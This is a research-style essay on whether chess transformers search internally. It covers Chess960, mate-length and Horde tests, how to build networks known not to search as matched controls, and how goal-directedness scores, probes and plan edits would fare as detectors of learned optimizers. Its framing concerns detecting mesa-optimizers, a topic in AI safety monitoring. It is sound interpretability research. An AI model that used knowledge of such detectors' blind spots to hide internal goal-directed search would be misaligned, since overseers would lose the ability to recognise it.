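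Ruoss and colleagues tested their smallest network (9 million parameters) on Lichess, where it earned a rating of 2054 in ordinary blitz and 1539 in Chess960. A player rated 515 points below an opponent should score about 5%. The comparison is rough because Lichess rates each variant separately. The test also did not include the network with 270 million parameters.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, reached a more favorable conclusion with their own 270-million-parameter network. It has the same design as Ruoss and colleagues' largest network, but they trained it to predict Stockfish's best move, on one sixteenth as many examples. Before training, they removed all positions with material that only pawn promotion can produce, such as three white queens, so that these would be new to the network. They also let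 it choose illegal moves.

| Test positions | Legal moves | Same first choice as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with unusual material | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Game positions with too many pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Boards crowded with white knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

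Mészáros and colleagues call this compositional generalization, meaning that the network applies rules it knows in combinations it has never seen. The rule about pinned pieces is the most demanding, because a player has to notice that moving a piece would expose the king. In the puzzles with unusual material, the network broke this rule in 4 of the 342 positions with a pinned piece. Choosing a legal move does not require comparing plans, however, because a stored rule about pieces that stand between a king and an enemy rook would be enough.

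The puzzles give the fairest comparison of move quality, since each usually has only one good move. Unusual material lowered accuracy by about 3 percentage points on the first move and by about 4 points, from 58.8% to 54.7%, on the whole solution. This is good evidence that the network has not simply stored positions. But a third queen moves like the first two, so heuristics about queens would also carry over.

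The results for Chess960 starting positions are weaker than they look. The network's move was among Stockfish's top ten in 88.8% of these positions, but White has at most 20 legal moves in each. The network and Stockfish both mostly avoid moving a pawn one square, which leaves about 12 moves, and a random choice among those would be in the top ten almost as often. The network advanced the c-pawn or the d-pawn two squares in 72% of the starting positions, compared with 28% for Stockfish. Its moves seem to have carried over from ordinary openings and to have depended little on where the pieces stood.

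The network's weakness in Chess960 is clearer in full games. Against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it scored 61% of the points in ordinary chess and 36% in Chess960. Full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides in the Chess960 games, so the network did worse even after the opening.

On Lichess, by contrast, the same network had a rating of 1550 in fast ordinary games and 1571 in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people, too, rely on memorized openings and lose that help in Chess960, whereas Stockfish searches the same way in both games. The network's opponents were people in 14% of the ordinary games and 57% of the Chess960 games, so the two ratings are hard to compare.

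The studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The evidence for generalization comes mainly from legal moves and puzzles, and the evidence against it mainly from games with engines, where both networks did worse. Playing legal moves requires only the rules for how the pieces move, but winning also requires evaluating where the moves lead.

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) used probes instead of games to examine the largest network of Ruoss and colleagues. They trained the probes to recognize six strategic ideas in ordinary positions, then tested them on 240 Chess960 positions that experts had labeled. With their most accurate method, accuracy for one idea, a well-supported knight deep in enemy territory, fell from 83.6% to 72.4%. Across all ideas and methods, accuracy fell by 1.5 to 11.7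 percentage points.

Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorized patterns. But the probes were also trained on ordinary positions, so they may have failed to transfer to Chess960 even if the network's knowledge did. Probes trained only on Chess960 did no better on the knight, at 72.5%, but they had far fewer training examples.

A program that searches might also lose strength in Chess960. AlphaZero-style programs use a learned network to decide which moves to explore, and a network that always favors the c-pawn and d-pawn would direct the search toward moving them. Running one network with and without tree search in both standard chess and Chess960 would test this. If the version with search lost just as much strength, the drop would not indicate whether a network searches. None of these studies made that comparison, so the drop is only slight evidence against internal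 search, and the legal moves are even weaker evidence for it.

### Longer winning lines

A program that searches every line to a fixed depth finds all forced mates within that depth and may miss longer ones. Its accuracy should stay near 100% up to that depth and then drop sharply. The accuracy of a network that relies on stored patterns should decline gradually as mates get longer, because longer combinations are rarer in training and depend on more details of the position.

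Lin et al. and Miłosz et al. both measured how often Leela's BT4 network solves forced mates of different lengths, using one forward pass per move.

| Mate in | Solved, Lin and colleagues | Solved, Miłosz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 97.0% | 98.8% |
| 3 | 89.0% | 92.6% |
| 4 | 77.6% | 77.2% |
| 5 | 70.7% | 58.0% |

For mates in one to four, both groups used the same 20,000 positions for each length. Miłosz and colleagues accepted any move that preserved the forced mate, which may explain their higher scores on short mates. For mates in five, they used 4,465 puzzles and excluded the longer mates that Lichess files under the same label. Excluding them should, if anything, have made the puzzles easier, so their lower score is hard to explain.

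By their count, BT4 misses only about 12 in 20,000 mates in one. The missed mate described earlier was therefore a rare failure.

Part of the decline is simple accumulation. A mate in five takes five correct moves, so a network that got each move right 95% of the time would solve only 77% of them. To estimate how often the network finds the first move of a mate in N, divide the accuracy at that length by the accuracy one move shorter:

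first-move success(N) ≈ accuracy(N) / accuracy(N − 1)

This assumes that after the right first move, the rest of a mate in five is about as hard as an ordinary mate in four. The estimates for mates in two, three, four and five are 98.9%, 93.7%, 83.3% and 75.2% with the data of Miłosz and colleagues, and 97.4%, 91.8%, 87.2% and 91.1% with the data of Lin and colleagues. Neither series drops sharply at any length, and the second rises between mates in four and mates in five.

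The probabilities that BT4 gives to complete solutions also decline gradually. Miłosz and colleagues multiplied the probabilities of the correct moves in each puzzle and took the geometric mean over all puzzles. The result was 0.915 for mates in one, then 0.819, 0.615, 0.344 and 0.161 for successively longer mates.

Further training also improved the results without adding layers. After the self-play training described earlier, the version with the penalty for abandoning plausible moves solved about 81% of mates in four, up from 77%. The 15-layer limit therefore does not explain all of the original network's failures on mates in four.

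A gradual decline does not rule out search, because only an exhaustive search has a sharp horizon. Monte Carlo tree search follows some lines much further than others, so the share of mates it misses could rise gradually with their length. The network may also find some of the mates it fails to play, since another Leela network sometimes finds a solution in its middle layers and then overrides it.

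Heuristics can solve long mates without representing the final position. The network runs again at every turn, so it can play one promising check after another and recognize the mate only when it is close. The length of the mate may not be the main difficulty, since it made no difference to Leela's accuracy on p.b.'s chess compositions.

BT4 did not solve every mate in two, whereas a reliable exhaustive search even two moves deep would have. The mate results are therefore good evidence that BT4 does not run such a search, but much weaker evidence against a selective or unreliable one.

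### More computation

A search program can turn extra computation into better moves. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, a Leela network was rated 2418 when it evaluated the position after each legal move and 2858 when it used 400 simulations of tree search. Mészáros and colleagues found that Stockfish chose the correct first move in 97.2% of the puzzles with unusual material at a search depth of 10 and in 99.4% at a depth of 30.

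A fixed network does the same arithmetic in easy and hard positions, so it cannot use extra time on the clock. This confirms that no adjustable search program runs around the network, but it does not rule out search inside it, because a small search spread over a fixed number of layers could not use extra time either.

Ruoss and colleagues instead varied the number of layers before training. They reasoned that a transformer may learn to carry out the repeated steps of a search across its layers, so a deeper network might search further. They trained small networks with the same number of parameters, so the deeper ones were narrower.

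| Layers | Puzzles solved | Same first choice as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.7% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 40.5% | 44.3% |
| 8 | 79.5% | 60.7% |
| 16 | 81.3% | 61.6% |
| 32 | 79.5% | 61.2% |

They conclude that performance improves with depth until about 16 layers, but the evidence for 16 is thin. With only 1,000 puzzles, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points, so the three deepest networks are practically tied. Agreement with Stockfish, measured on many more positions, rose by only 0.9 points between 8 and 16 layers. The network with four layers also did worse than the one with two. Neither search nor heuristics would explain this, so something about the training probably affected the results.

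There is no sign in their three main networks that extra layers bring a special advantage. The networks with 9 million and 136 million parameters both have 8 layers, but the second is four times as wide and rated 234 points higher in the tournament. The widening multiplied the parameters by about 15, or nearly four doublings, so each doubling gained roughly 60 points. The largest network is as wide as the second but has 16 layers, which doubled the parameters again and gained only another 40 points. Returns often shrink as networks grow, so this doesn't show that adding width is better than adding depth.

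If the networks were refining stored heuristics and gained little from more steps, their performance should plateau. But a network that searched could also plateau, because the narrower layers of the 32-layer model may have made each step less accurate. Depth can also improve heuristics, since a network builds complicated patterns out of simpler ones layer by layer. The ablation is therefore very weak evidence for or against search.

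A network that can run the same layers repeatedly would allow a sharper test. If it kept improving over more rounds than it ran in training, stored answers would be a poor explanation for the improvement.

### A different goal

Changing the goal in chess is like devaluing a rat's food. In the variant King of the Hill, for example, a player can also win by moving the king to the center of the board. If a programmer adds this condition to a search program, the program will find any such win within its search depth. A policy distilled from ordinary chess will probably still keep its king safe until someone retrains it.

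Mészáros and colleagues came close to this test with Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king. White still wins by checkmate, but Black wins by capturing all the pawns. Standard Stockfish cannot play Horde because its goal is checkmate, so they used Fairy-Stockfish, which supports chess variants. They did not retrain their own network or give it any information about the new goal.

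The network finished last, behind even the weakest engine, but Mészáros and colleagues report that it won 31 of 250 games as White and 76 of 250 as Black. They point out that it played better with the new goal than with the familiar one, and say that as Black it learned that captures help.

The figure of 76 wins as Black appears to be a mistake. According to the paper's table of results, the engines won 205 of the 250 games in which the network played Black, and no game was a draw, so the network won 45. The 76 is its total for both colors, which matches its overall score of 15%.

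Black was also the easier side. In 1,000 games between the engines, Black won 613, about 1.6 times as many as White. The network won about 1.5 times as many games with Black as with White, so the advantage of playing Black is enough to explain its better results on that side, without any adaptation to the goal. Capturing undefended pieces is a good habit in ordinary chess too, so a player that didn't know the new goal would still win some games.

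The network's poor overall result is also hard to interpret. Besides changing the goal, Horde removes a king and fills half the board with pawns, so the network may have failed because the positions were unfamiliar.

Failing even a cleaner test would not rule out search. A rat can taste that the food has become unpleasant, but a chess network's input doesn't specify the goal. A network that searched internally for checkmate would therefore keep doing so even after the goal changed, like the agent that learned to reach red things instead of doors. A test that classified every network with a fixed objective as searchless would miss the mesa-optimizers that most concern Hubinger and colleagues.

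A searchless player can also pass a crude version of the test. If a programmer changed the code around the Stockfish-trained network to pick the move with the lowest predicted value instead of the highest, the player would immediately start choosing losing moves, even though the network itself had not changed.

A fairer test would train a network on several goals, with the goal included in the input, and then test it on a new goal. Stored answers could not easily explain success unless the new goal closely resembled the old ones.

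### How much weight each test can bear

A result favors one explanation only as far as that explanation makes it more likely:

new odds of search = old odds × P(result if it searches) / P(result if it uses heuristics)

As an invented example, suppose that 90% of networks using heuristics would lose a lot of strength in Chess960, and that 60% of searching networks would too, because their learned evaluations break down. Someone who started with even odds should lower the probability of search to 40% after seeing the drop. If only 5% of searching networks would lose that much strength, the probability would fall to about 5%. How informative the test is depends on how real searchers with learned evaluations behave in Chess960, which these studies did not measure.

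A searcher whose evaluation function fails in unfamiliar positions would play worse in both Chess960 and Horde, so failing both tests is only slightly more informative than failing one. Multiplying the two ratios as if they were independent would exaggerate the evidence.

The mate results deserve the most weight because they rule out a specific mechanism, at least for BT4. The Chess960 results should shift the estimate slightly toward heuristics, while the layer ablation and Horde results should hardly change it. None of these tests can show that a network is a valid negative control, since a small and unreliable search could produce all the same failures.

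## How can one build a control that matches a planner and is known not to search?

If tests cannot show that an existing network does not search, one can instead build a network whose mechanism is known from the start. But a network capable enough to imitate a planner may learn to search. One too simple to search usually performs worse than the planner, or differs so much internally that a detector could tell them apart without measuring search.

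The table lists the main options, starting with the one most certain not to search. The later ones resemble the networks that developers would want to test.

| Construction | What rules out search | What remains unmatched |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup network | anyone can read its weights, and none of them compares options | design, activations, all inputs outside the table |
| Student with few layers or little width | theorems about what such networks can compute | skill on hard inputs |
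| Student with the planner's own design | at best, an analysis of its weights | training data, behavior on unusual inputs |
| Large distilled chess network | nothing so far | moves, values, often design |

### Writing a table into a network

Chess already has players that work by retrieval. An endgame tablebase lists the result of every position with only a few pieces left. Programmers build it backward from checkmate. They mark the positions where Black is mated, then those where White can mate at once, then those where Black cannot avoid such a position, and so on. This exhaustive search ends before anyone uses the table. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) contrasts tablebases with engines, which play strong moves in any position but usually cannot guarantee that a move is best.

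A tablebase normally stores results and distances, not moves. To play from it, a program looks up the position after each legal move and picks the best, so it still loops over options and compares them. A cleaner control would store the chosen move for each position.

One endgame is small enough to work through. Haque, Wei and Müller (2021), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela on endgames with three and four pieces. For king and queen against king, they used 20,743 positions in which the choice of move can change the result, counting mirror images as one position. With 400 simulations of tree search, Leela made no mistakes, meaning that it never turned a win into a draw or a draw into a loss. They ran the search on a single thread to keep it consistent from run to run. An experimenter could therefore record Leela's move in every position, at a cost of about 8.3 million simulations,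 and write the record into a network with one hidden layer:

1. The input has 194 units, one for each of the three pieces on each of the 64 squares and two for the side to move. Every position turns on exactly four of them.
2. The hidden layer has 20,743 units, one per position. Each unit has a weight of 1 from the four inputs of its own position and 0 from the others. Its activation is

   h = max(0, matching inputs − 3)

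   which is 1 for its own position and 0 for any other.
3. The output has one unit for each of the 1,968 moves in the encoding of Ruoss and colleagues. Each hidden unit has a weight of 1 to the move that Leela chose and 0 to the rest.

This network has about 45 million weights, more than AlphaZero's 27.6 million, although only 103,715 of them are nonzero. It agrees with Leela's search in all 20,743 positions. It cannot search, because only one hidden unit is active at a time and the network never represents a second move or a later position to compare.

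A network that stores its moves in a lookup table is easy to recognize if only one hidden unit is active for each position. No trained chess network has a layer with a single active unit, so a detector could respond to that alone. In a position outside the table, no hidden unit is active and the network has no preferred move. Adding layers that copy their input would match the planner's depth but not its activations. An ordinary transformer trained to memorize the table would have activations more like the planner's, but training might find some other way to produce the moves, so the experimenter could no longer be certain that the network doesn't search.

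Tables also grow quickly. The endgame of king and queen against king and rook has 1,579,833 positions in the same study, which would take about 3.5 billion weights. According to Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete*, there are 423,836,835,667,331 positions with seven pieces. Heavy compression lets the tablebase store them in 18.4 terabytes, about a third of a bit per position, but a network with one unit per position cannot compress them this way. A later partial table for eight pieces, announced in Lichess' *Op1*, takes up 63 tebibytes and covers roughly 1.3% of the positions. Lookup controls for chess will therefore remain limited to small endgames.

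Mazes have a similar limit. The robot's table of turns failed when someone blocked a corridor, but a larger table could include the blocked maze too. With one-way corridors between N junctions, there are 2^(N(N−1)) possible maps, each with N(N−1) pairs of start and goal. A table covering every pair on every map needs 49,152 entries for four junctions, about 21 million for five and about 32 billion for six. For four or five junctions, a table could match a route planner on every possible map, so blocking corridors would not distinguish the table from the planner.

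### Few layers can still search

A student with very few layers has no room for a long serial calculation, but it could still search, because it can process many lines at once and join short lines into longer ones.

Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, found a trained network that does this. The network receives a start, a goal and a list of one-way connections between points, and must give the next point on a path to the goal. They trained 6-layer transformers on maps of up to 41 points, generated so that simple shortcuts would not help. The network became nearly perfect on new maps. To find out how, they changed its attention weights one at a time, noted which ones affected the answer, and traced which parts of the input those weights depended on.

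In almost all cases, the network's computation fitted a method called path-merging. For each point, the network stores the set of points reachable from it. If point 3 is in the set for point 1, and point 5 is in the set for point 3, a layer can add point 5 to the set for point 1. Each layer does this for all points at once, so the distance covered can double with each layer. The same analysis did not find path-merging in an untrained network.

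*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified transformer that decides whether a path connects two points. Its input is a matrix A with 1s along the diagonal and wherever two points are directly connected. The entry of A^k for two points counts the routes of k steps between them, where a step may stay in place, so a positive entry means a path of at most k steps exists. Each layer can multiply three copies of the result so far, which triples the maximum path length covered, so L layers cover paths of up to 3^L steps.

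*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) studies depth-first search, which follows one branch at a time and backtracks from dead ends until it finds the goal. A two-layer network can do this by writing out each step and reading its own record before choosing the next. With k layers, where k is at least 3, the network can also look ahead 1 + 2^(k−3) steps when it chooses a branch. The paper includes computer-checked proofs of these results.

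| Layers | One step per layer | Doubling | Tripling | Look-ahead in depth-first search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 9 | none added |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 81 | 3 |
| 8 | 8 | 256 | 6,561 | 33 |
| 16 | 16 | 65,536 | about 43 million | 8,193 |

These figures don't estimate how far ahead a chess network could look, because in the path tasks every point is already in the input and the layers only have to combine them. A chess network is given only the current position and has to compute later ones. With about 30 legal moves per position, there are roughly 900 continuations after two moves and 27,000 after three, so a network representing them all would soon exceed its capacity. But comparing the immediate results of 30 moves takes little capacity and few sequential steps. A shallow chess network could do that in parallel, which would make it a small optimizer.

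Limiting width doesn't help much either, because a network too narrow to hold 30 scores would also be too narrow to play well. Thirty scores, each in one of 128 bins, take only 210 bits. The smallest of Ruoss and colleagues' three main networks has about 20,000 numbers per layer, 256 for each of its 79 input positions.

### What the theorems can certify

A control requires proof that a network is unable to do something, but the theoretical results mostly describe what networks can do. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that some transformer with d layers decides connectivity on every map with at most 2^((d−20)/2) points. This bound is 1,024 points for 40 layers but only 1/4 for 16 layers, so the theorem guarantees nothing about a 16-layer network, which may still be able to do the task.

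A well-known argument that transformers of fixed depth cannot search depends on a conjecture. Circuits of fixed depth can closely approximate these transformers, and *Let Me Think!* (2025) explains that computer scientists commonly believe, but have not proved, that such circuits cannot decide graph connectivity. Even if the conjecture is true, it concerns graphs that grow without bound. A chessboard always has 64 squares, so the conjecture does not rule out search on it. Width can also make up for some lack of depth. *Depth-Width tradeoffs in Algorithmic Reasoning of Graph Tasks with Transformers* (2025) ranks graph tasks by how wide a transformer of constant depth must be to solve them.

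A control's reach also depends on which positions in the input can exchange information. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) reports that networks that pass messages only between connected points need far more layers than transformers to decide connectivity, because information has to travel along the map one connection at a time. Such a network would have a firmer limit on its reach, but it would not match the planner's design if the planner is a transformer.

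Ma and Sojoudi prove that, on maps with many connections, the size of a one-layer transformer (attention heads × width × numerical precision) must grow with the square of the number of points, even if it only has to find the one connection that leaves a given point. But the theorem gives a rate of growth without a usable constant, so an experimenter cannot use it to tell whether a particular network is too small. It also applies only to networks that must be right on every map, so a smaller one could still succeed on many of them.

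Ye and colleagues prove a more useful, exact limit. If a network in their simplified design has no negative weights and never connects two separate points by mistake, it cannot recognize a connection longer than 3^L steps, where L is the number of layers. For two layers, the limit is nine steps. Suppose that a two-layer network of this design, with no negative weights, correctly reports a connection of 12 steps. It cannot have reached that answer by reliably joining paths, even if it joins them correctly on shorter connections, so it must be using a shortcut that would fail on some other map. An experimenter could build a test set entirely from such inputs, provided that the network gets enough of them right to match a planner.

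A shallow network usually will not match a planner. Ye and colleagues trained networks with two and three layers, and both were more than 99% accurate up to the limit but unreliable beyond it. The chess students of Ruoss and colleagues also solved far fewer puzzles when they were very shallow.

Small endgames are easier for shallow networks, so a shallow student might match a deep network fairly well there. The network that Stockfish uses to evaluate positions has only four layers. *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) compared it with Leela's much deeper network in endgames with three to five pieces, using almost no search. Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of winning positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, while Leela made mistakes in 1.32% and 1.07%. But Stockfish's network scores positions instead of choosing moves, so a program outside it still has to compare the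 options. Four layers are also enough for a small parallel comparison inside a network.

### The same design with a different method

A student network with the same architecture and size as a searching network, trained on that network's outputs, would be the closest internal match. The risk is that the student learns the same search. Ye and colleagues show that the training data can determine whether it does, and their work comes closest to a matched pair with evidence from the weights.

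The experiments began with standard two-layer transformers trained on random maps of 20 points. These were almost perfect on new random maps. But on maps made of two separate chains of 10 points, they almost never got every pair of points right, even though two layers should be able to handle paths of up to nine steps, the longest in these maps. The networks had learned that points with many connections usually belong together, which works well on random maps but poorly on separate chains or clusters.

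In the simplified design, the two methods use separable parts of the weights. If relabeling the points does not affect how a layer works, and its weights are not negative, Ye and colleagues prove that its weight matrix W has the form

W = P ⊗ I + Q ⊗ J

Here I is the identity matrix, J is a matrix of ones, and ⊗ places a scaled copy of the matrix on its right in each block of W. The part with I combines information only between connected points and computes powers of A. The part with J adds up information from all points, whether or not they are connected, which gives counts such as how many neighbors each point has. The share of the squared weight in each part shows how far the network relies on each method.

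Training on maps with paths of at most 3^L steps raised the path-finding part's share to nearly 100%, and the corresponding standard transformer then succeeded on the separate chains. Maps with longer paths strengthened the counting part, because path-joining cannot detect those connections but counting neighbors often can. An experimenter could therefore train one network on each kind of data and test both on random maps where they are nearly always right. If each question has one correct answer, networks with accuracies a and b must agree on at least a + b − 1 of the questions, so two networks with 99% accuracy agree at least 98% of the time.

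The same result suggests that ordinary distillation may produce a student that searches. Training tends to favor the planner's method if the student has enough layers to run it and it always works on the training examples. The students most like the planner, trained on its typical problems, are therefore the most likely to search. The experimenter could reduce this risk by giving the student fewer layers than its teacher and training it mostly on problems too hard for the student, but this would make the pair less alike in design and training data.

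The counting network is also not a pure negative control, because training on unrestricted maps produced a mixture in which the path-finding part was often still strong. A possible remedy is to set that part to zero and measure how much accuracy remains, but Ye and colleagues do not report this experiment. Behavior alone would not reveal such a mixture, since a network in their tests still answered perfectly on separate chains when about a tenth of its squared weight lay outside the path-finding part. The exact separation applies only to the simplified design. For standard transformers, the evidence is their behavior on chains and clusters.

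Failure on unusual inputs is not enough to establish that a network doesn't search. Saparov and colleagues trained another copy of their transformer on random maps without removing the shortcuts. It did poorly when the goal was five steps away, but most of its training maps required only one or two steps, and a network can search correctly over two steps and still fail at five. On larger maps, even networks trained on data with the shortcuts removed often failed to learn the task from some random initializations. This gives pairs of networks with the same design and training data but very different skill.

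Game programs offer less controlled examples. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) took an AlphaZero network trained on its own tree search and tested it on every legal position in tic-tac-toe. Without search, the network's policy was not optimal. In one position it chose a winning move while its value output predicted a loss. Leela's developers also train some networks on games that other Leela networks played against themselves. Haque and colleagues report that these students, called J networks, are stronger than the T networks that supplied the games. So a student may be weaker or stronger than its teacher, and nobody has established how either kind of student chooses its moves.

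### Large distilled chess networks

Networks such as the student of Stockfish are the most realistic controls because they play the whole game of chess at a high level, but no analysis or theorem rules out search inside them. There is evidence of look-ahead in Leela, so any of these networks might also search. The student also often chooses a different move from Stockfish, and its activations are hard to compare with Stockfish's because Stockfish is not a transformer.

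Leela with its tree search and Leela without it are a much closer match in small endgames. The stronger network that Haque and colleagues tested made no mistakes in either mode, in the 20,743 positions with a queen or in 24,692 with a rook. But both players contain the same network, so the pair can only test detectors that rely on behavior, not ones that read activations. The close match is also specific to that network's weights. Sadmine and colleagues used another Leela network, which made 173 mistakes in 18,081 winning positions with a queen.

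Running time can also reveal which member of a pair searches. Ruoss and colleagues measured an average of 4.3 milliseconds per move for Leela's policy network and 116.1 milliseconds for Leela with 400 simulations. A test of behavior should hide this difference.

### The searching partner

A matched pair also needs a network that is known to search. TreeQN has a tree search built into its design. The transformer studied by Saparov and colleagues learned its path-merging method, and the evidence for that method comes from analyzing individual inputs. Ma and Sojoudi give explicit weights for a two-layer network that performs depth-first search, so its mechanism is as certain as a lookup network's. However, its search is spread over many outputs, and the basic version takes any unvisited branch without judging where it leads. The deeper versions check what lies ahead before choosing, which is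 closer to search in the sense used here.

### How to match the pair

Whichever construction the experimenter uses, "matched" needs a definition that someone else could check. A reasonable procedure would be:

1. **Fix the planner.** Its choices depend on how long it searches. In one pawn endgame that Haque and colleagues examined, Leela's network preferred the winning move, its search preferred a drawing move with up to 1,600 simulations, and from 2,700 simulations onward it played the winning move. The experimenter should therefore state the number of simulations and any random settings.
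2. **Match what goes in.** Both networks should receive the same information, including earlier positions if either of them uses these. They should have similar numbers of layers and weights and learn from the same positions. Any exception belongs in the report, since a detector might respond to it.
3. **Measure agreement on moves.** This is the share of positions where both make the same choice. If the planner's search is partly random, its agreement with itself on a second run sets a realistic ceiling. A sample also leaves some uncertainty: if 1,000 independent positions produce no disagreement, the true rate could still be about 0.3%. For a small endgame, the experimenter can check every position.
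4. **Compare the whole distribution over moves.** If p(a) is the planner's share of visits to move a and q(a) is the student's probability for it, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

   D = Σ p(a) ln(p(a) / q(a))

   and equals zero only if the distributions are identical.
5. **Measure the value lost per move.** For each position, subtract the value of the chosen move from the value of the best one, then average. The values should come from a tablebase or a strong engine that is not part of the pair.
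6. **Report hard positions separately.** These include positions where the planner changes its choice after searching longer, because search demonstrably affects its play there.

The divergence can expose differences that agreement misses. Suppose the planner divides its visits among three moves as 60%, 30% and 10%, and two students agree with its first choice. The student with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10% has a divergence of 0.02, while the one with 60%, 10% and 30% has a divergence of 0.22.

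Average value loss can also be misleading. Sadmine and colleagues measured it in four-piece endgames where one engine chose correctly and the other did not. The averages were about 408 centipawns for Leela's mistakes and 282 for Stockfish's, but the standard deviations were 1,739 and 1,476. A few very large blunders can dominate the average, so the experimenter should also report how often each player loses a large amount of value.

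When the match is poor, keeping only the positions where both players choose the same move would raise agreement to 100%, but those positions would be mostly easy ones, in which a planner might make the same choice without searching. If this selection is unavoidable, the result applies only to positions of that kind.

Easy positions can hide a mismatch even without selection. If a pair agrees on 99% of easy positions and 40% of hard ones, and 5% of positions are hard, the overall agreement is still 96%. Haque and colleagues' results for queen against rook show this pattern. Leela's network made mistakes in about 0.25% of all positions, but in 2% of the drawn ones, which are only 3.4% of the total. With 400 simulations, its error rate in drawn positions fell to 0.03%. Search also corrected every mistake in positions where the outcome was only a few moves away. A single agreement figure for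 this endgame would mostly reflect positions where the network rarely needed search.

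## How would existing kinds of detector score on a matched pair?

Suppose an experimenter has a pair of networks that passes these checks, even on hard positions. One network searches and the other does not, but both give the same probabilities to the same moves. A sound optimizer detector should flag only the network that searches. The table gives a prediction for each main family of detectors, based on how those detectors work.

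| What the detector uses | Searching network | Searchless partner |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior on the matched inputs | any score | the same score |
| A probe for future moves | high | low or high, depending on what the network encodes |
| An edit to a represented plan | high | low if it has no plan, high if it follows a remembered one |
| Tests for candidates, evaluation and comparison | high on all three | low on evaluation |

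### Scores computed from behavior

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define a behavioral score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we can attribute goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict its behavior. For a given goal, the method considers policies that reach each possible level of success but are otherwise as random as possible. MEG measures how much better the best of these predicts the system's choices than a uniform guess does:

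MEG(π) = max over π* of E_π [ Σ ( log π*(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the system's policy, π* ranges over the partly random policies, d is the choice made in situation s, and n is the number of options. The sum covers all decisions. In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it heads for the cheese 80% of the time, the best model does too, and the score is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5, or about 0.19. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69.

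The calculation uses only the policy, the goal and the environment, which leads to a short proof about any score of this kind:

1. If a detector uses only outputs on the matched inputs, its score is a function F(π) of the policy on those inputs.
2. If π₁ = π₂ on those inputs, then F(π₁) = F(π₂).

A detector that must answer yes or no will therefore be right about exactly one network in each pair.

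Real pairs match only approximately. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can get very different MEG scores if their first actions differ and lead to different parts of the environment. If two chess players agree on 99% of moves, independently from move to move, they will agree on 40 moves in a row only 67% of the time. A difference in their scores could come from games in which they diverge and have nothing to do with search.

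MEG also depends on how skilled the agent is. MacDermott and colleagues tested it in a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal square without going over a cliff, and the score fell as they replaced more of an optimal policy's actions with random ones. An accurate lookup table would therefore score higher than a careless planner.

MEG therefore cannot detect optimizers as the 2019 definition describes them. This is not a mistake in MEG, because on Dennett's view systems that behave identically should get the same score. MacDermott and colleagues accept that methods based on a network's internal algorithm could have advantages, and they hope to apply MEG to goals defined over a network's hidden states. The proof would not cover that version, because two networks can have the same outputs and different hidden states.

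### Probes for future moves

A network can encode its future moves without searching for them. If the policy and environment are deterministic, the current state determines everything that follows, so features that help choose the current move can also carry information about later ones. In the knight sacrifice discussed earlier, recognizing the pattern is enough to identify the rook move that follows.

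*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives a simpler example. A model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on does not need to plan, but a probe could probably predict many of its future outputs.

Something similar seems to happen in language models. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) trained a linear map to predict later words from the activations of the model Gemma 2. They then removed features one at a time and compared how much each removal changed the prediction of the next word and of later words. The map relied more on features that mattered mainly for the next word, so its success at predicting later words did not show that the model had prepared for them.

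Baselines can rule out some other explanations for a probe's success. Probing a copy of the network with random weights shows how much of the success comes from the network's design, and the control tasks described earlier show how much the probe can memorize. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, by Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), adds a probe that receives the raw input. For an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, probes on its activations predicted its future moves far better than probes on the board itself. The smallest probes had only 160 parameters, too few to work out a route, so the information must have come from the agent. However, this baseline cannot show whether the agent searched for the route or recognized it.

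Answering that question requires a searchless partner of equal skill. The useful measure is the difference in the probe's accuracy between the two networks, which could well be close to zero if the partner is a trained student that encodes the same continuations.

The lookup network described earlier would be a much easier test. Each position activates its own hidden unit, so a probe trained on some positions would do no better than guessing on the rest. The probe could score 100% if the experimenter tested it on its training positions. This control could be used to detect careless testing but would reveal little about how the probe performs on trained networks.

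### Editing a plan

The Sokoban agents are the best available positive reference for detectors that intervene on a network. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agents are recurrent networks that run the same three layers three times before each move and keep their activations from one move to the next. They learned from reward alone and play without an external search program, so they too are searchless in the sense used here.

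Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Either prediction could be "never". Across the whole board, these predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

To test whether the agent used these routes, they built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short one. They edited the activations g on selected squares by adding the probe's vector w for the answer they wanted:

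g′ = g + w

The edit marked squares on the short route as "never" and gave a direction for the start of the long route. It counted as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

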